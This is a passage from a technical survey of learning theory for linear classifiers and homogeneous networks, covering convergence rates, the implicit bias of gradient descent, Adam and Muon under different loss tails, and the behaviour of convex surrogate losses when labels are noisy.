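The theorem assumes a Lipschitz loss ℓ and a symmetric, strictly convex potential φ that is twice continuously differentiable inside the interval and zero at both ends. Strict convexity excludes the hinge loss. Instead of self-bounding, the theorem requires a finite exponent α, defined through the potential. At slope μ the loss equals μφ'(μ) − φ(μ), and substituting this into the definition of α shows that, for small losses, the slope is at least a constant times ℓ^α. The exponent therefore limits how fast the slope can vanish, whereas self-bounding limits how large the slope can be.

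The proof is the perceptron argument again. As long as the average loss is above ε, some example has a slope of at least a constant times (ε/n)^α, so each step increases w·w\* by at least γη/n times that amount. Meanwhile the split reference point of Wu and colleagues limits the length of w. If the loss reaches zero at a finite margin m, that limit does not grow with time at all, and gradient descent reaches a loss of ε within a number of steps of order

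(n^(1+α) / γ²) · (4m/η + L) · ε^(−α),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. (Bao and colleagues call m the separation margin of the loss, which is unrelated to γ.)

| Loss | Self-bounding | Reaches zero at | α | Steps, as a power of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes | never | 1 | ε⁻¹ |
| Semi-circle, (√(z² + 4) − z)/2 | yes | never | 2 | ε⁻⁴ |
| Tsallis, 1 < q ≤ 2 | no | q/(q − 1) | 1/q | ε^(−1/q) |
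| Modified Huber | no | 1 | 1/2 | ε^(−1/2) |
| Rényi, q = 2 | no | 2 | 1/3 | ε^(−1/3) |

The Tsallis and Rényi losses are named after the generalised entropies that serve as their potentials. Bao and colleagues conclude that the better rates come from the loss reaching zero at a finite margin, not from self-bounding. They also observe that the fast phase for the logistic loss starts only after every training example is classified correctly, so it could be an artefact of the loss never reaching zero.

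The theorem does show that self-bounding is unnecessary for convergence with large steps, but the comparison of rates is less convincing. With γ = 0.1, n = 100 and η = 1, the bound for a loss of 0.0001 is about 50 million steps for the modified Huber loss and more than 10 billion for the logistic loss. Yet Wu and colleagues' theorem gives a logistic loss of 0.000018 after 12 million steps on such data. The perceptron argument is crude for the logistic loss, as the semi-circle row also suggests, since ordinary small-step theory gives that smooth loss a better rate than ε⁻⁴. An average loss of 0.0001 also means different things for different losses. Classifying every training example correctly requires ε of order 1/n, and the bound for the modified Huber loss then becomes n²/γ², well above the perceptron's 1/γ².

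### Adam and curvature bounded by the loss

Adam and RMSProp, two of the most common training algorithms for neural networks, divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Under a self-bounding loss, gradients shrink with the loss, so this division makes the steps grow in much the same way as dividing by the loss does. Vaswani, Sun and Babanezhad (2026), in *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness*, start from the condition

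largest curvature of F at w ≤ H₀ + H₁F(w),

where F is the training objective. Logistic regression satisfies it with H₀ = 0 and H₁ equal to the largest squared input length. The curvature condition already contains self-bounding. For a nonnegative objective it implies that the gradient's length is at most √(2H₀F + H₁F²), which is √H₁ · F when H₀ = 0.

They also need a lower bound on the gradient, ‖∇F‖ ≥ μF for some μ > 0. Under both conditions, if H₀ = 0 and each step moves the weights a fixed distance η ≤ 1/√H₁ against the gradient, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − μη + H₁η². For the exponential loss on inputs of length 1 with margin γ = 0.1, μ is 0.1, and the bound is smallest at η = 0.05, where it equals 0.9975. Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size has no such guarantee, and its loss falls only like 1/t.

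Vaswani and colleagues prove that full-batch versions of RMSProp and Adam with a constant step size reduce the loss by a constant factor at each step on separable data, for networks with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and a smoothed leaky ReLU. They also prove that gradient descent, momentum, AdaGrad and AMSGrad are slower on the logistic loss with a single weight. AdaGrad divides the step size by the accumulated size of all past gradients, and AMSGrad divides it by the largest estimate of gradient size so far, so the effective step size of either method cannot grow as the gradient shrinks.

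The network theorem requires the ratio of slope to loss to stay between two positive constants at every margin. The exponential loss meets this condition with a ratio of exactly 1, but the logistic loss does not, because at very negative margins its slope levels off at 1 while the loss keeps growing. For logistic regression, the lower bound ‖∇F‖ ≥ μF holds with μ = γ/2 once the average loss is at most (log 2)/n. While the average loss is above that level, Vaswani and colleagues use the cruder bound ‖∇F‖ ≥ γ/(3n).

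## How the tail of the loss decides which classifier training approaches

If one linear classifier separates the training data, infinitely many usually do, and they disagree on new inputs. Gradient descent still approaches a particular one. Theorists call this the implicit bias of training because no term in the objective specifies it. Which classifier training approaches depends on the tail of the loss and on the training algorithm.

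### Weights that grow without limit

On separable data the average logistic loss has no minimiser, as noted earlier. The same is true of every strictly decreasing loss, because adding a multiple of a separating vector to the weights w raises every margin. Gradient descent with small steps drives the logistic loss towards zero by raising all the margins without limit, which makes w grow without limit too, and only its direction, w/‖w‖, affects the predictions. (Training with the hinge loss can stop at finite weights.)

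If two training points have margins 1 and 2 when w has length 1, scaling w to length B changes their margins to B and 2B. The table shows the slope of the loss at the farther point divided by its slope at the nearer one.

| B | Logistic loss | Loss 1/(1 + z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.0068 | 0.298 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.252 |

For the logistic loss the ratio is about exp(−B), so the farther point has almost no weight in training once B is large. For a loss that falls like z^(−b), the slope falls like z^(−(b+1)) and the ratio approaches (1/2)^(b+1), which is 1/4 in the last column. (Here b is the power in the loss. The earlier definition of a polynomial tail used the power in the slope, which is b+1.) With an exponential tail, the relative weight of two points depends on the difference between their margins, which grows with B, so eventually only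 the closest points count. With a polynomial tail it depends on the ratio of the margins, which stays the same, so all the points continue to count.

### Exponential tails and the maximum margin

The maximum-margin classifier is the unit vector with the largest separation margin. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches its direction from any starting point, given separable data, a small enough fixed step size, and a smooth, decreasing loss whose slope has a tight exponential tail. The proof does not need convexity. After t steps the weights are

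w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder stays bounded for almost every data set, and for the others it grows no faster than log log t.

The weight grows logarithmically because the loss has an exponential tail. With one weight w, one example at x = 1 and step size η, each gradient descent step adds about η exp(−w) to w. So exp(w) grows by about η per step, and after t steps w is about log(ηt).

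The slopes of the loss determine the direction of w. Each gradient step adds to w a sum of the vectors yx, each weighted by the size of the slope at that point's margin. Once the margins are large, only the points closest to the decision boundary contribute noticeably, so w ends up close to a nonnegative combination of their vectors yx. The optimality conditions of the maximum-margin problem describe exactly this kind of vector.

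The direction w/‖w‖ converges very slowly. On almost every data set, its distance from the limit shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of about a thousand, but the error in the direction only halves. According to Soudry and colleagues, Nacson and others proved that the exponential tail gives the fastest convergence among slopes of the form exp(−z^ν) with ν above 1/4, and conjectured that no other tail does better. Dividing each gradient by its size speeds up convergence considerably.

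A constant term in the score changes the limit slightly. If training treats it as one more weight, gradient descent approaches the classifier that minimises the squared length of all the weights including the constant, whereas the standard support vector machine leaves the constant out of that length.

### Polynomial tails and a lone point

For each length B, let w̄(B) be the explicitly regularised solution, meaning the weights of length at most B with the lowest average loss. Ji and colleagues prove that, for any convex loss that strictly decreases to zero, gradient descent with small steps on separable data approaches the same direction as w̄(B) does as B grows, if either approaches a direction at all. The direction of gradient descent can therefore be found by studying w̄(B). It is the maximum-margin direction if the loss has an exponential tail. If the tail is polynomial, the direction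 exists but can be different.

Their example has n − 1 copies of the point (0.1, 0.1) and one point at (0.6, −0.8), all with label +1. The largest separation margin is 0.136 whatever n is. For the loss 1/z at large margins, minimising the average loss over directions gives these separation margins in the limit:

| n | Exponential tail | Tail 1/z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.079 |
| 10,000 | 0.136 | 0.0096 |
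| 1,000,000 | 0.136 | 0.00099 |

At the limit, the slope on the lone point must balance the combined slopes of the n − 1 copies. If the slope is 1/z², the lone point's margin must be about √n times smaller than theirs. With an exponential tail, it only has to be smaller by about log n, a gap that becomes negligible relative to the margins as the weights grow. For a loss with tail z^(−b), the margin on this data set is of order n^(−1/(b+1)). Ji and colleagues show that the margin for a polynomial tail never has a worse dependence on n than this. They also show that for any loss covered by their theorem, the limiting direction, if there is one, has a margin of at least γ²/(2n), where γ is the largest separation margin.

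The limiting direction may also not exist. For the loss that alternates between exp(−z) and 1/z, Ji and colleagues choose the switching points so that the direction of w̄(B) keeps oscillating as B grows.

The theorem also covers data that no linear classifier separates completely. It splits the data into examples that conflict with one another and examples that can still be separated. In the directions spanned by the conflicting examples, the weights converge to a single finite point. In the perpendicular directions, they grow without limit, and the tail of the loss determines the direction they approach, as before.

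### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights θ by a positive number c multiplies its score by c^L. ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms have this property. Scaling up the weights multiplies every margin by the same factor without changing any prediction, so the useful quantity is the normalised margin, the smallest margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L.

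Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume an exponential-type loss, such as the exponential, logistic or cross-entropy loss. They also assume that the training loss at some point becomes low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the true normalised margin shrinks to zero. Any limit point of the weights' direction, suitably scaled, satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for minimising ‖θ‖² with every margin at least 1, but it need not have the largest normalised margin. The theorem covers gradient descent only for networks that are smooth in their weights. For ReLU networks, it covers only gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

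The earlier model with score a·b·x is homogeneous of order 2. On one example with x = 1 and label +1, its normalised margin is ab/(a² + b²), which is at most 0.5. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so the whole path from the weights (10, 0.1) follows from that one equation:

| Margin ab | Logistic loss | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.098 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.186 |
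| 103 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.45 |

The loss becomes negligible long before the normalised margin gets close to its limit. Lyu and Li also saw this in convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits. With a fixed step size, the normalised margin was still only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes over the training data). A step size that grew as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

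### Sample and step counts

In their paper on halfspaces, Frei and colleagues compare the two tails at a finite time. They assume that every input has bounded length and that some unit vector separates the distribution with margin γ. To reach an error rate of ε, gradient descent on the average training loss needs the following, up to constants and, in the second row, logarithmic factors:

| Tail of the loss | Training examples | Steps |
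|---|---|---|
| z^(−b) | 1/(γ² ε^(2+2/b)) | 1/(γ² ε^(1+2/b)) |
| Exponential | 1/(γ² ε²) | 1/(γ² ε) |

The proof compares gradient descent with the separating vector scaled up to length V, which gives every example a margin of at least Vγ. To bring the loss z^(−b) down to ε, V has to be about ε^(−1/b)/γ. For a loss with an exponential tail, V only has to be about log(1/ε)/γ. The numbers of examples and steps the proof requires both grow with V². For ε = 0.01 and b = 1, V² is about 10,000/γ² with the polynomial tail and about 21/γ² with the exponential tail.

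Frei and colleagues warn that the gap may be an artefact of their analysis, since nobody had proved matching lower bounds. This is plausible because the proof bounds the error rate by the average loss, so even small losses on correct predictions raise the bound, and a heavy tail makes those losses larger.

Later analysis has narrowed the gap in the number of examples. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (2025) bounds the test loss after T steps on n examples. For two classes and T = n, the bound falls like n^(−b/(b+2)), up to logarithmic factors. By this bound, with b = 1 and a fixed γ, a test loss of 0.01 takes about 10⁶ examples, where the table gives 10⁸. Both figures come from upper bounds.

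### Importance weights

Some tasks call for a classifier other than the one with the largest margin. Suppose the training data contain ten times as many cats as dogs, but the classifier will later be used on equal numbers of both. A standard correction multiplies the loss on each example by an importance weight, here 10 for dogs and 1 for cats. If the loss has an exponential tail, the effect of these weights fades as training continues, because a weight of 10 has the same effect as ten copies of the example, and copying a point does not move the maximum-margin boundary.

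Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, prove that the correction lasts under a polynomial tail. For a loss that falls like z^(−b), gradient descent on separable data approaches the unit vector θ that classifies every example correctly and minimises

Σ ωᵢ / (yᵢ θ·xᵢ)^b,

where ωᵢ is the importance weight of example i. The starting point does not affect this limit, and neither does the shape of the loss at small margins.

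Two training examples with label +1 lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has an importance weight of 8. With the logistic loss and a step size of 1, their margins after t steps are about log t and log t + log 8 when t is large. The heavier example's margin is 15 per cent larger after a million steps, and this percentage tends to zero as training continues. If the loss instead has the tail 1/z, the heavier example's margin approaches twice the other, because the ratio of the margins tends to the cube root of 8.

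The cube root also explains a surprising condition in one of their theorems. The training data form two clusters with perpendicular centres, the larger cluster has τ times as many examples as the smaller, and new data come equally from both. The usual importance weight for the smaller cluster would be τ, but their theorem for the tail 1/z uses a weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³, which balances the total slopes of the two clusters. In high dimension, the error rate then goes to zero as the number of training examples grows, if the cluster centres are far enough from the origin. The maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least 1/8 here when the imbalance is severe.

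Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks, which their theorems do not cover. One data set had ten cat images for every dog image, and the other had photographs of faces from four groups of very unequal size. They trained without regularisation and continued after the networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Importance weights hardly changed the results with cross-entropy but improved accuracy on balanced test data with the polynomial loss. The polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 per cent.

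The polynomial loss had less of an advantage in two comparisons. Early stopping helped both losses when they used importance weights, and with it the polynomial loss was only similar to or somewhat better than cross-entropy on the face data. On the cats and dogs data, a modified cross-entropy designed for unbalanced classes had a mean accuracy 2 per cent higher than the polynomial loss after thorough tuning, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

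### How the optimizer changes the direction

The limits so far assume gradient descent, which steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Steepest descent under another norm does the same with length measured in that norm. On separable data, if the loss has an exponential tail, it maximises the margin relative to that norm.

With a single training example at (2, 1) labeled +1, gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (2, 1), while a method that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate moves them along (1, 1). The direction (1, 1) gives the largest margin when the size of the weights is measured by their largest coordinate in absolute value. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that full-batch Adam approaches the same kind of solution in linear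 logistic regression.

Li, Tang and Zou study training in which each step uses only a batch of the examples. Ordinary SGD with small steps still approaches the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. Steepest descent normalises each step, and without momentum they can guarantee that it correctly classifies every separable data set only if the batch contains all the training data. With momentum, a running average of past gradients, it approximately maximises the margin, and the shortfall from the maximum shrinks as the batches grow or the average gets longer. With variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient using a full gradient computed once per epoch, it reaches the exact full-batch limit for any batch size, but more slowly.

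With one example per batch, two classes and no momentum, the slope of the surrogate loss only scales the gradient, so normalising the gradient removes the loss from the update. Under the Euclidean norm each step is proportional to y x/‖x‖, so every example counts equally however large its margin is. On the three-group data set where the linear loss failed earlier, the weights move in the direction of the average of these unit vectors, about (0.486, −0.197). This direction misclassifies the second group, a quarter of the data, although the data are separable and even if the loss is logistic.

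Muon is an optimizer for training language models. Its idealised form replaces the gradient matrix of each layer's weights with one that has the same singular vectors and all nonzero singular values equal to 1. On separable linear problems, idealised Muon maximises the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weights. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that Muon as used in practice has a different limit. The practical version divides the gradient G by ‖G‖ + ε, with ε = 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1.

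As the loss falls, ‖G‖ becomes much smaller than ε. The division then gives roughly G/ε, and the polynomial is almost linear near zero, so the update becomes nearly a gradient descent step. The deviations from gradient descent have a finite sum, and the direction approaches the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier, just as it does under gradient descent. Momentum does not change this for the logistic loss.

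In their one-example problem, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the ratio of the two learned diagonal weights is 2 for the Euclidean limit and 1 for idealised Muon. If ε is zero, the five practical iterations give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, which matches neither. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu recover the idealised limit at a fixed ε by using a simpler polynomial and letting the number of iterations grow with the logarithm of the step count. All these results concern full-batch training of linear classifiers.

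For networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) writes the loss as exp(−φ(z)), where φ is increasing and convex and has bounded first and second derivatives. The first derivative of φ is the size of the loss's slope divided by the loss, so bounding it gives the self-bounding condition, and convexity means that this ratio never falls as the margin grows. The logistic loss meets these conditions, with a ratio that rises from 0 to 1, but a loss with a polynomial tail fails the convexity condition because its ratio falls to zero.

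### Training that stops

Training can stop long before the classifier gets close to its limit. In the example with an importance weight of 8, the margins under the logistic loss come within 1 per cent of each other only after about 10⁹⁰ steps, so in practice the importance weights still affect the classifier on that problem, although they do not affect its limit. The effect of ε on Muon also appears late, because the size of the gradient falls to 10⁻⁷ only when the typical margin is about 16. A model whose gradients stay well above that level never enters the regime that the theorem describes.

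Training favors close points long before the direction converges. Under the logistic loss, a point with a margin of 5 has about 20 times the weight of a point with a margin of 8. But at margins around 1, a point gets almost the same weight under either tail, as the first row of the slope table shows.

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, far beyond the usual stopping point:

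| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubles while the validation error falls. The theory predicts this for linear classifiers. As the weights grow, the loss on any validation example that the limiting classifier gets wrong grows like log t, even if the boundary improves. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend watching the validation error when deciding whether to stop. The run is weaker evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy, because most of the improvement came before epoch 400, while the network was still correcting training errors. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the next 3,600 epochs.

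Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, studies the early phase of training. In his simulations, the direction of w lines up with the maximum-margin direction long before the length of w stops changing much. He proves that, for small steps, the cosine of the angle between the two directions rises at a rate of order log log t and no faster, up to a limit that depends on the data. If the separation margin is γ, the guaranteed cosine is γ in general and about √γ on favourable data. With γ = 0.1, these are 0.1 and about 0.32.

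This guarantee is modest. If training starts at zero and no input is longer than 1, the first step points along the average of y x, and its cosine with the maximum-margin direction is already at least γ. The theorem improves on this by allowing other starting points. For γ = 0.1, even with the most favourable constant, its explicit bound on the time to raise the cosine by 0.1 exceeds exp(10⁸⁶). Bao lists a better explanation of the fast alignment in the simulations as an open problem, and suggests that it will need further assumptions about the data.

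Under explicit regularisation with a fixed penalty on the squared length of the weights, the best weights generally do not point in the maximum-margin direction. Ji and colleagues show that stopping training late gives roughly the same direction as a very weak penalty, and they leave open what aggressive early stopping does for general losses.

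## What convex surrogates leave unsolved when labels are wrong

Linear classifiers show how much harm a convex surrogate can do when some labels are wrong. Gradient descent can bring their average surrogate loss as close to its lowest value as desired, so if the resulting halfspace still makes far more errors than the best one, the optimiser is not the cause.

The size of the harm depends on the kind of noise. Random classification noise flips every label with the same probability η < ½. Massart noise lets the probability vary with the input but keeps it at or below some η < ½. If a halfspace generated the clean labels, it remains the best possible classifier under either kind of noise. Adversarial (or agnostic) noise, which the network theorem allows, is unrestricted.

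Frei and colleagues recount in their paper on halfspaces that, when label noise is adversarial, guaranteeing an error within a constant multiple of OPT is NP-hard without assumptions about the inputs. With Gaussian inputs, reaching an error of OPT + ε probably takes time exponential in 1/ε. Fast algorithms therefore aim for an error within a constant multiple of OPT on well-behaved inputs.

### When every convex loss picks the wrong side

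Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give an example with a single input coordinate. In one version of it, 99 per cent of the points lie close to zero, half at x = 0.01 with label +1 and half at x = −0.01 with label −1. The other 1 per cent have wrong labels, half at x = 1 with label −1 and half at x = −1 with label +1. Any positive weight w misclassifies only that 1 per cent. Its average loss is

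0.99 ℓ(0.01w) + 0.01 ℓ(−w),

and the derivative of this at w = 0 is (0.0099 − 0.01)ℓ'(0), which is positive because ℓ'(0) is negative. By convexity the loss keeps rising for w > 0, so the best weight is negative and misclassifies 99 per cent of the points. The argument uses nothing about the loss except convexity and a negative derivative at zero.

In this example, the share of wrong labels is about as large as the distance from the correct points to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues also study data with a larger margin relative to the share of wrong labels. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1, and that some weights of length at most B give all but a share ν of the points a margin of at least 1. The points with this margin then lie at least 1/B from the boundary. The hinge loss of these weights is zero on those points and at most B + 1 on the rest, so its average is at most (B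 + 1)ν. The hinge minimiser's average loss is no higher, and the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss, so the minimiser's error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν.

For any other convex loss, there are distributions of this kind on which the minimiser has an error rate of at least (B + 1)ν/2, or one half if that is smaller. The hinge loss's guarantee is therefore within a factor of 2 of the best possible for a convex loss. The lower bound also grows linearly in B for the logistic loss, but it grows like B² for the squared hinge loss and like exp(B) for the exponential loss. With B = 10 and ν = 0.1 per cent, minimising the hinge loss gives an error rate of at most 1.1 per cent, while minimising the exponential loss can give 12.5 per cent. These are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to the error on a typical data set.

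### Balancing three groups of points

Frei and colleagues prove an upper bound for gradient descent that depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary. Let v̄ be the unit vector of the best halfspace, and scale it to length V. If inputs have length at most 1 and the loss is decreasing and 1-Lipschitz, the average loss of V v̄ splits into three parts:

- Points that v̄ gets wrong make up a share OPT of the data. Their margins are at least −V, so each has a loss of at most ℓ(0) + V.
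- Points that v̄ gets right, but that lie within γ of its boundary, make up at most a share φ(γ), where φ is the soft-margin function from the network proof. Each has a loss of at most ℓ(0).
- The remaining points have margins of at least Vγ, so each has a loss of at most ℓ(Vγ).

Given enough steps and examples, gradient descent gets within any ε of this total. Since the loss is at least ℓ(0) on every error,

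error rate ≤ [(ℓ(0) + V) OPT + ℓ(0) φ(γ) + ℓ(Vγ) + ε] / ℓ(0).

A larger weight norm V lowers the loss on the remaining points but raises it on the wrong ones. For the logistic loss, V = log(1/OPT)/γ brings the loss on the remaining points down to OPT. Up to a logarithm, the bound then has order OPT/γ + φ(γ), the same trade-off as in the network theorem. Under anti-concentration, γ = √OPT again gives an error rate of order √OPT. If every input lies at least γ₀ from the boundary, the order is again OPT/γ₀.

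With a density of at most 1 and OPT = 0.01 per cent, the best choices are V ≈ 270 and γ ≈ 0.02, which give a logistic bound of 8.5 per cent. The hinge loss needs only V = 1/γ, because it is zero at a margin of 1. This removes the logarithm and lowers the bound to 2.8 per cent.

The Lipschitz condition matters most for misclassified points. With the squared hinge loss, the same calculation has about V² in place of V, and balancing the terms gives an error rate of order OPT^(1/3). With the exponential loss, a misclassified point can have a loss of exp(V), which is about 5 × 10²¹ at V = 50.

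### What an adversary can do to Gaussian inputs

The square root could come from convex losses themselves or only from the proof. To show that it comes from the losses, a lower bound has to give an example of data on which the minimiser itself performs badly.

The linear loss, 1 − z, is the easiest case to work out. Its best direction is the average of y x. If the inputs are two-dimensional Gaussian and the clean label is the sign of the first coordinate, this average is (0.798, 0). An adversary then flips the 0.1 per cent of labels for which y x₂ is below −3.09. Each flip raises that point's contribution to the second coordinate of the average by 2|x₂|, so points farther out turn the boundary more. The flips raise the second coordinate to 0.0067. The boundary turns by 0.0085 radians, which raises the error rate to about 0.37 per cent, or 3.6 times OPT.

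Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, prove that a single noisy distribution of this kind defeats every convex, decreasing, non-constant loss at once. The adversary flips labels only at points far from the origin, and every halfspace close to the best one then has a nonzero gradient under every such loss. The minimiser must therefore lie farther away. The resulting error rates depend on how often inputs fall far out:

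| Inputs | Any convex loss, at least of order | Their non-convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | OPT √log(1/OPT) | OPT |
| Log-concave | OPT log(1/OPT) | OPT |
| Heavy-tailed with parameter s > 2 | OPT^(1 − 1/s) | OPT |

The logarithm appears because, in a Gaussian, the most distant fraction OPT of the points lies at a distance of about √(2 log(1/OPT)), and the damage is proportional to the fraction times the distance. These results concern only scaling. With the constants in the proof, the lower bound for Gaussian inputs exceeds OPT itself only when OPT is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

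### A distribution that forces the square root

For light-tailed inputs, a gap remained between the lower bound of OPT times a logarithm and the upper bound of about √OPT. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) closed it for the logistic loss by constructing a two-dimensional distribution on which the exact minimiser of the average logistic loss has an error rate of at least √OPT/(60π) when OPT is at most 1/100.

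The best halfspace predicts the sign of the first coordinate, x₁, so its boundary is the vertical axis. The data come from four pieces:

- Two tiny squares, one at the lower right with label −1 and one at the upper left with label +1, hold all the wrong labels. Their total share is OPT.
- Two thin strips run along the vertical axis. One lies just to the right of its upper half and the other just to the left of its lower half. Each is √OPT wide and 1 long.
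- Two squares at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) even out the spread of the inputs, so that both coordinates have the same variance.
- A uniform disc of radius 1 holds the rest of the data, which is more than half.

At OPT = 0.01, the shares are 1, 20, 6.6 and 72.4 per cent.

The wrong labels keep the weight vector from growing much longer than 1/√OPT, because a longer vector would make the loss on the tiny squares too high. At that length, points in the strips have margins of at most about 10, so the slope of the loss at those points does not vanish. Turning the weight vector upwards, away from (1, 0), increases the margin of every strip point. The disc is symmetric about the horizontal axis, so its loss counteracts this turn only once the angle is of order √OPT. Ji and colleagues show that the minimiser turns by at least √OPT/30, so its decision boundary misclassifies the corresponding wedge of the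 disc.

The distribution is bounded and satisfies the conditions behind the upper bound of Frei and colleagues, so √OPT is the right order for the logistic loss under those conditions. But because the constant is small, the lower bound √OPT/(60π) exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.00003. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales as noise becomes rare and gives no useful number at ordinary noise rates.

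### Why a smooth density helps

The strips in this distribution have sharp edges. Ji and colleagues prove that the logistic minimiser reaches an error rate of order OPT if the inputs are bounded and spread out in every direction, and their density changes gradually as one moves around the origin. For unbounded inputs with exponential tails, the error rate is of order OPT up to logarithmic factors.

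The proof compares the minimiser, with length R, to a vector of the same length in the best direction. Let θ be the angle between the two. The points on which they disagree cost the minimiser at least cRθ², for some constant c. It can make up this cost in two ways. The wrong labels give it an advantage of at most RθOPT, for inputs of length at most 1. The correct points near the boundary also matter, because the logistic loss charges for small positive margins, so it favours a boundary with fewer points nearby. This advantage is at most of order 1/R in general, and at most of order θ/R if the density is smooth. Hence

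cRθ² ≤ RθOPT + (order 1/R, or order θ/R).

R is at least of order 1/√OPT. In the general case, the last term allows θ to be of order 1/R, which can be as large as √OPT. With a smooth density, dividing by Rθ leaves OPT plus a term of order 1/R², and both are of order OPT.

For Gaussian inputs, the density is the same in every direction, so the advantage from nearby correct points is zero. The logistic minimiser then comes within a logarithmic factor of OPT, so the square root in the three-part bound is an artefact of the proof.

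### A second stage with the perceptron loss

The perceptron loss, max(−z, 0), charges nothing for correct predictions, so it has no preference for a boundary with fewer points nearby. Ji and colleagues use it to repair the logistic solution without assuming a smooth density. (They call it the hinge loss.)

It cannot do the job alone, because it is not calibrated and w = 0 minimises it on any data. The method therefore runs in two stages:

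1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a limit on the length of the weights, finds a unit vector v at an angle of order √OPT from the best direction.
2. SGD on the perceptron loss starts from v. After each step, it moves the weights back into the region w·v ≥ 1 if they have left it, which keeps them away from zero.

The warm start matters because the region w·v ≥ 1 may exclude the unit vector of the best halfspace. Reaching the region requires multiplying that vector's length by 1/cos θ₀, where θ₀ is its angle to v, which raises its perceptron loss by a fraction of about θ₀²/2. The loss before stretching is at most OPT for inputs of length at most 1, so if θ₀² is of order OPT, the extra loss is of order OPT². A vector at angle θ to the best direction has a perceptron loss at least about cθ² − θOPT higher than a vector of equal length in that direction, so θ must be of order OPT. If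 v were off by a fixed angle, the extra loss would be of order OPT, and the same argument would allow θ to be of order √OPT.

For bounded inputs, the best step of the second stage has an expected error rate of order OPT + ε. For inputs with exponential tails, the OPT term is multiplied by log(1/OPT), and the method needs about d/ε² examples in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of convex stages can remove the log(1/OPT) factor.

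### Non-convex losses and other algorithms

Diakonikolas and colleagues train unit-length weights on the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(z/σ)), where σ sets the width of the region where the slope is large. On well-behaved inputs, including the heavy-tailed ones in the table, any point with a small enough gradient is close to the best direction or its opposite. SGD needs about d/ε⁴ examples to reach an error rate of order OPT + ε.

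If the width σ is too small, nearly all the weight falls on points close to the current boundary, and the adversary may have flipped all of their labels. If σ is too large, the final direction is imprecise, because the guaranteed angle is proportional to σ. A constant multiple of OPT works, but OPT is unknown, so the algorithm tries a grid of widths and keeps the halfspace with the fewest errors on fresh data. The proof uses a multiple of at least 32,768 for the simplest parameter values, so this guarantee, too, describes only how the error scales with OPT.

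*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) shows the same contrast when an adversary can also move each input by a distance r. Training on the worst perturbation gives an error rate of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, with typical convex losses, and of order OPT with a sigmoid loss. Both the error rate and OPT are adversarial in the sense used earlier.

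More recent work goes beyond a single surrogate. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) reaches error OPT + O(ε) with a classifier that also resists small input changes, but it needs on the order of d^(1/ε²) examples, up to logarithms in the exponent. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) speeds up algorithms that must return a halfspace and extends them to combinations of several halfspaces.

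The halfspaces discussed so far pass through the origin. With an arbitrary offset, the rarer class may lie in a distant tail of the inputs, and a small error relative to that tail need not mean a small error overall. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) extends constant-factor guarantees from Gaussian to log-concave inputs in this setting. Its method uses a convex hinge-type objective only to rescale the data before the main learning step.

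### Random flips and boosting

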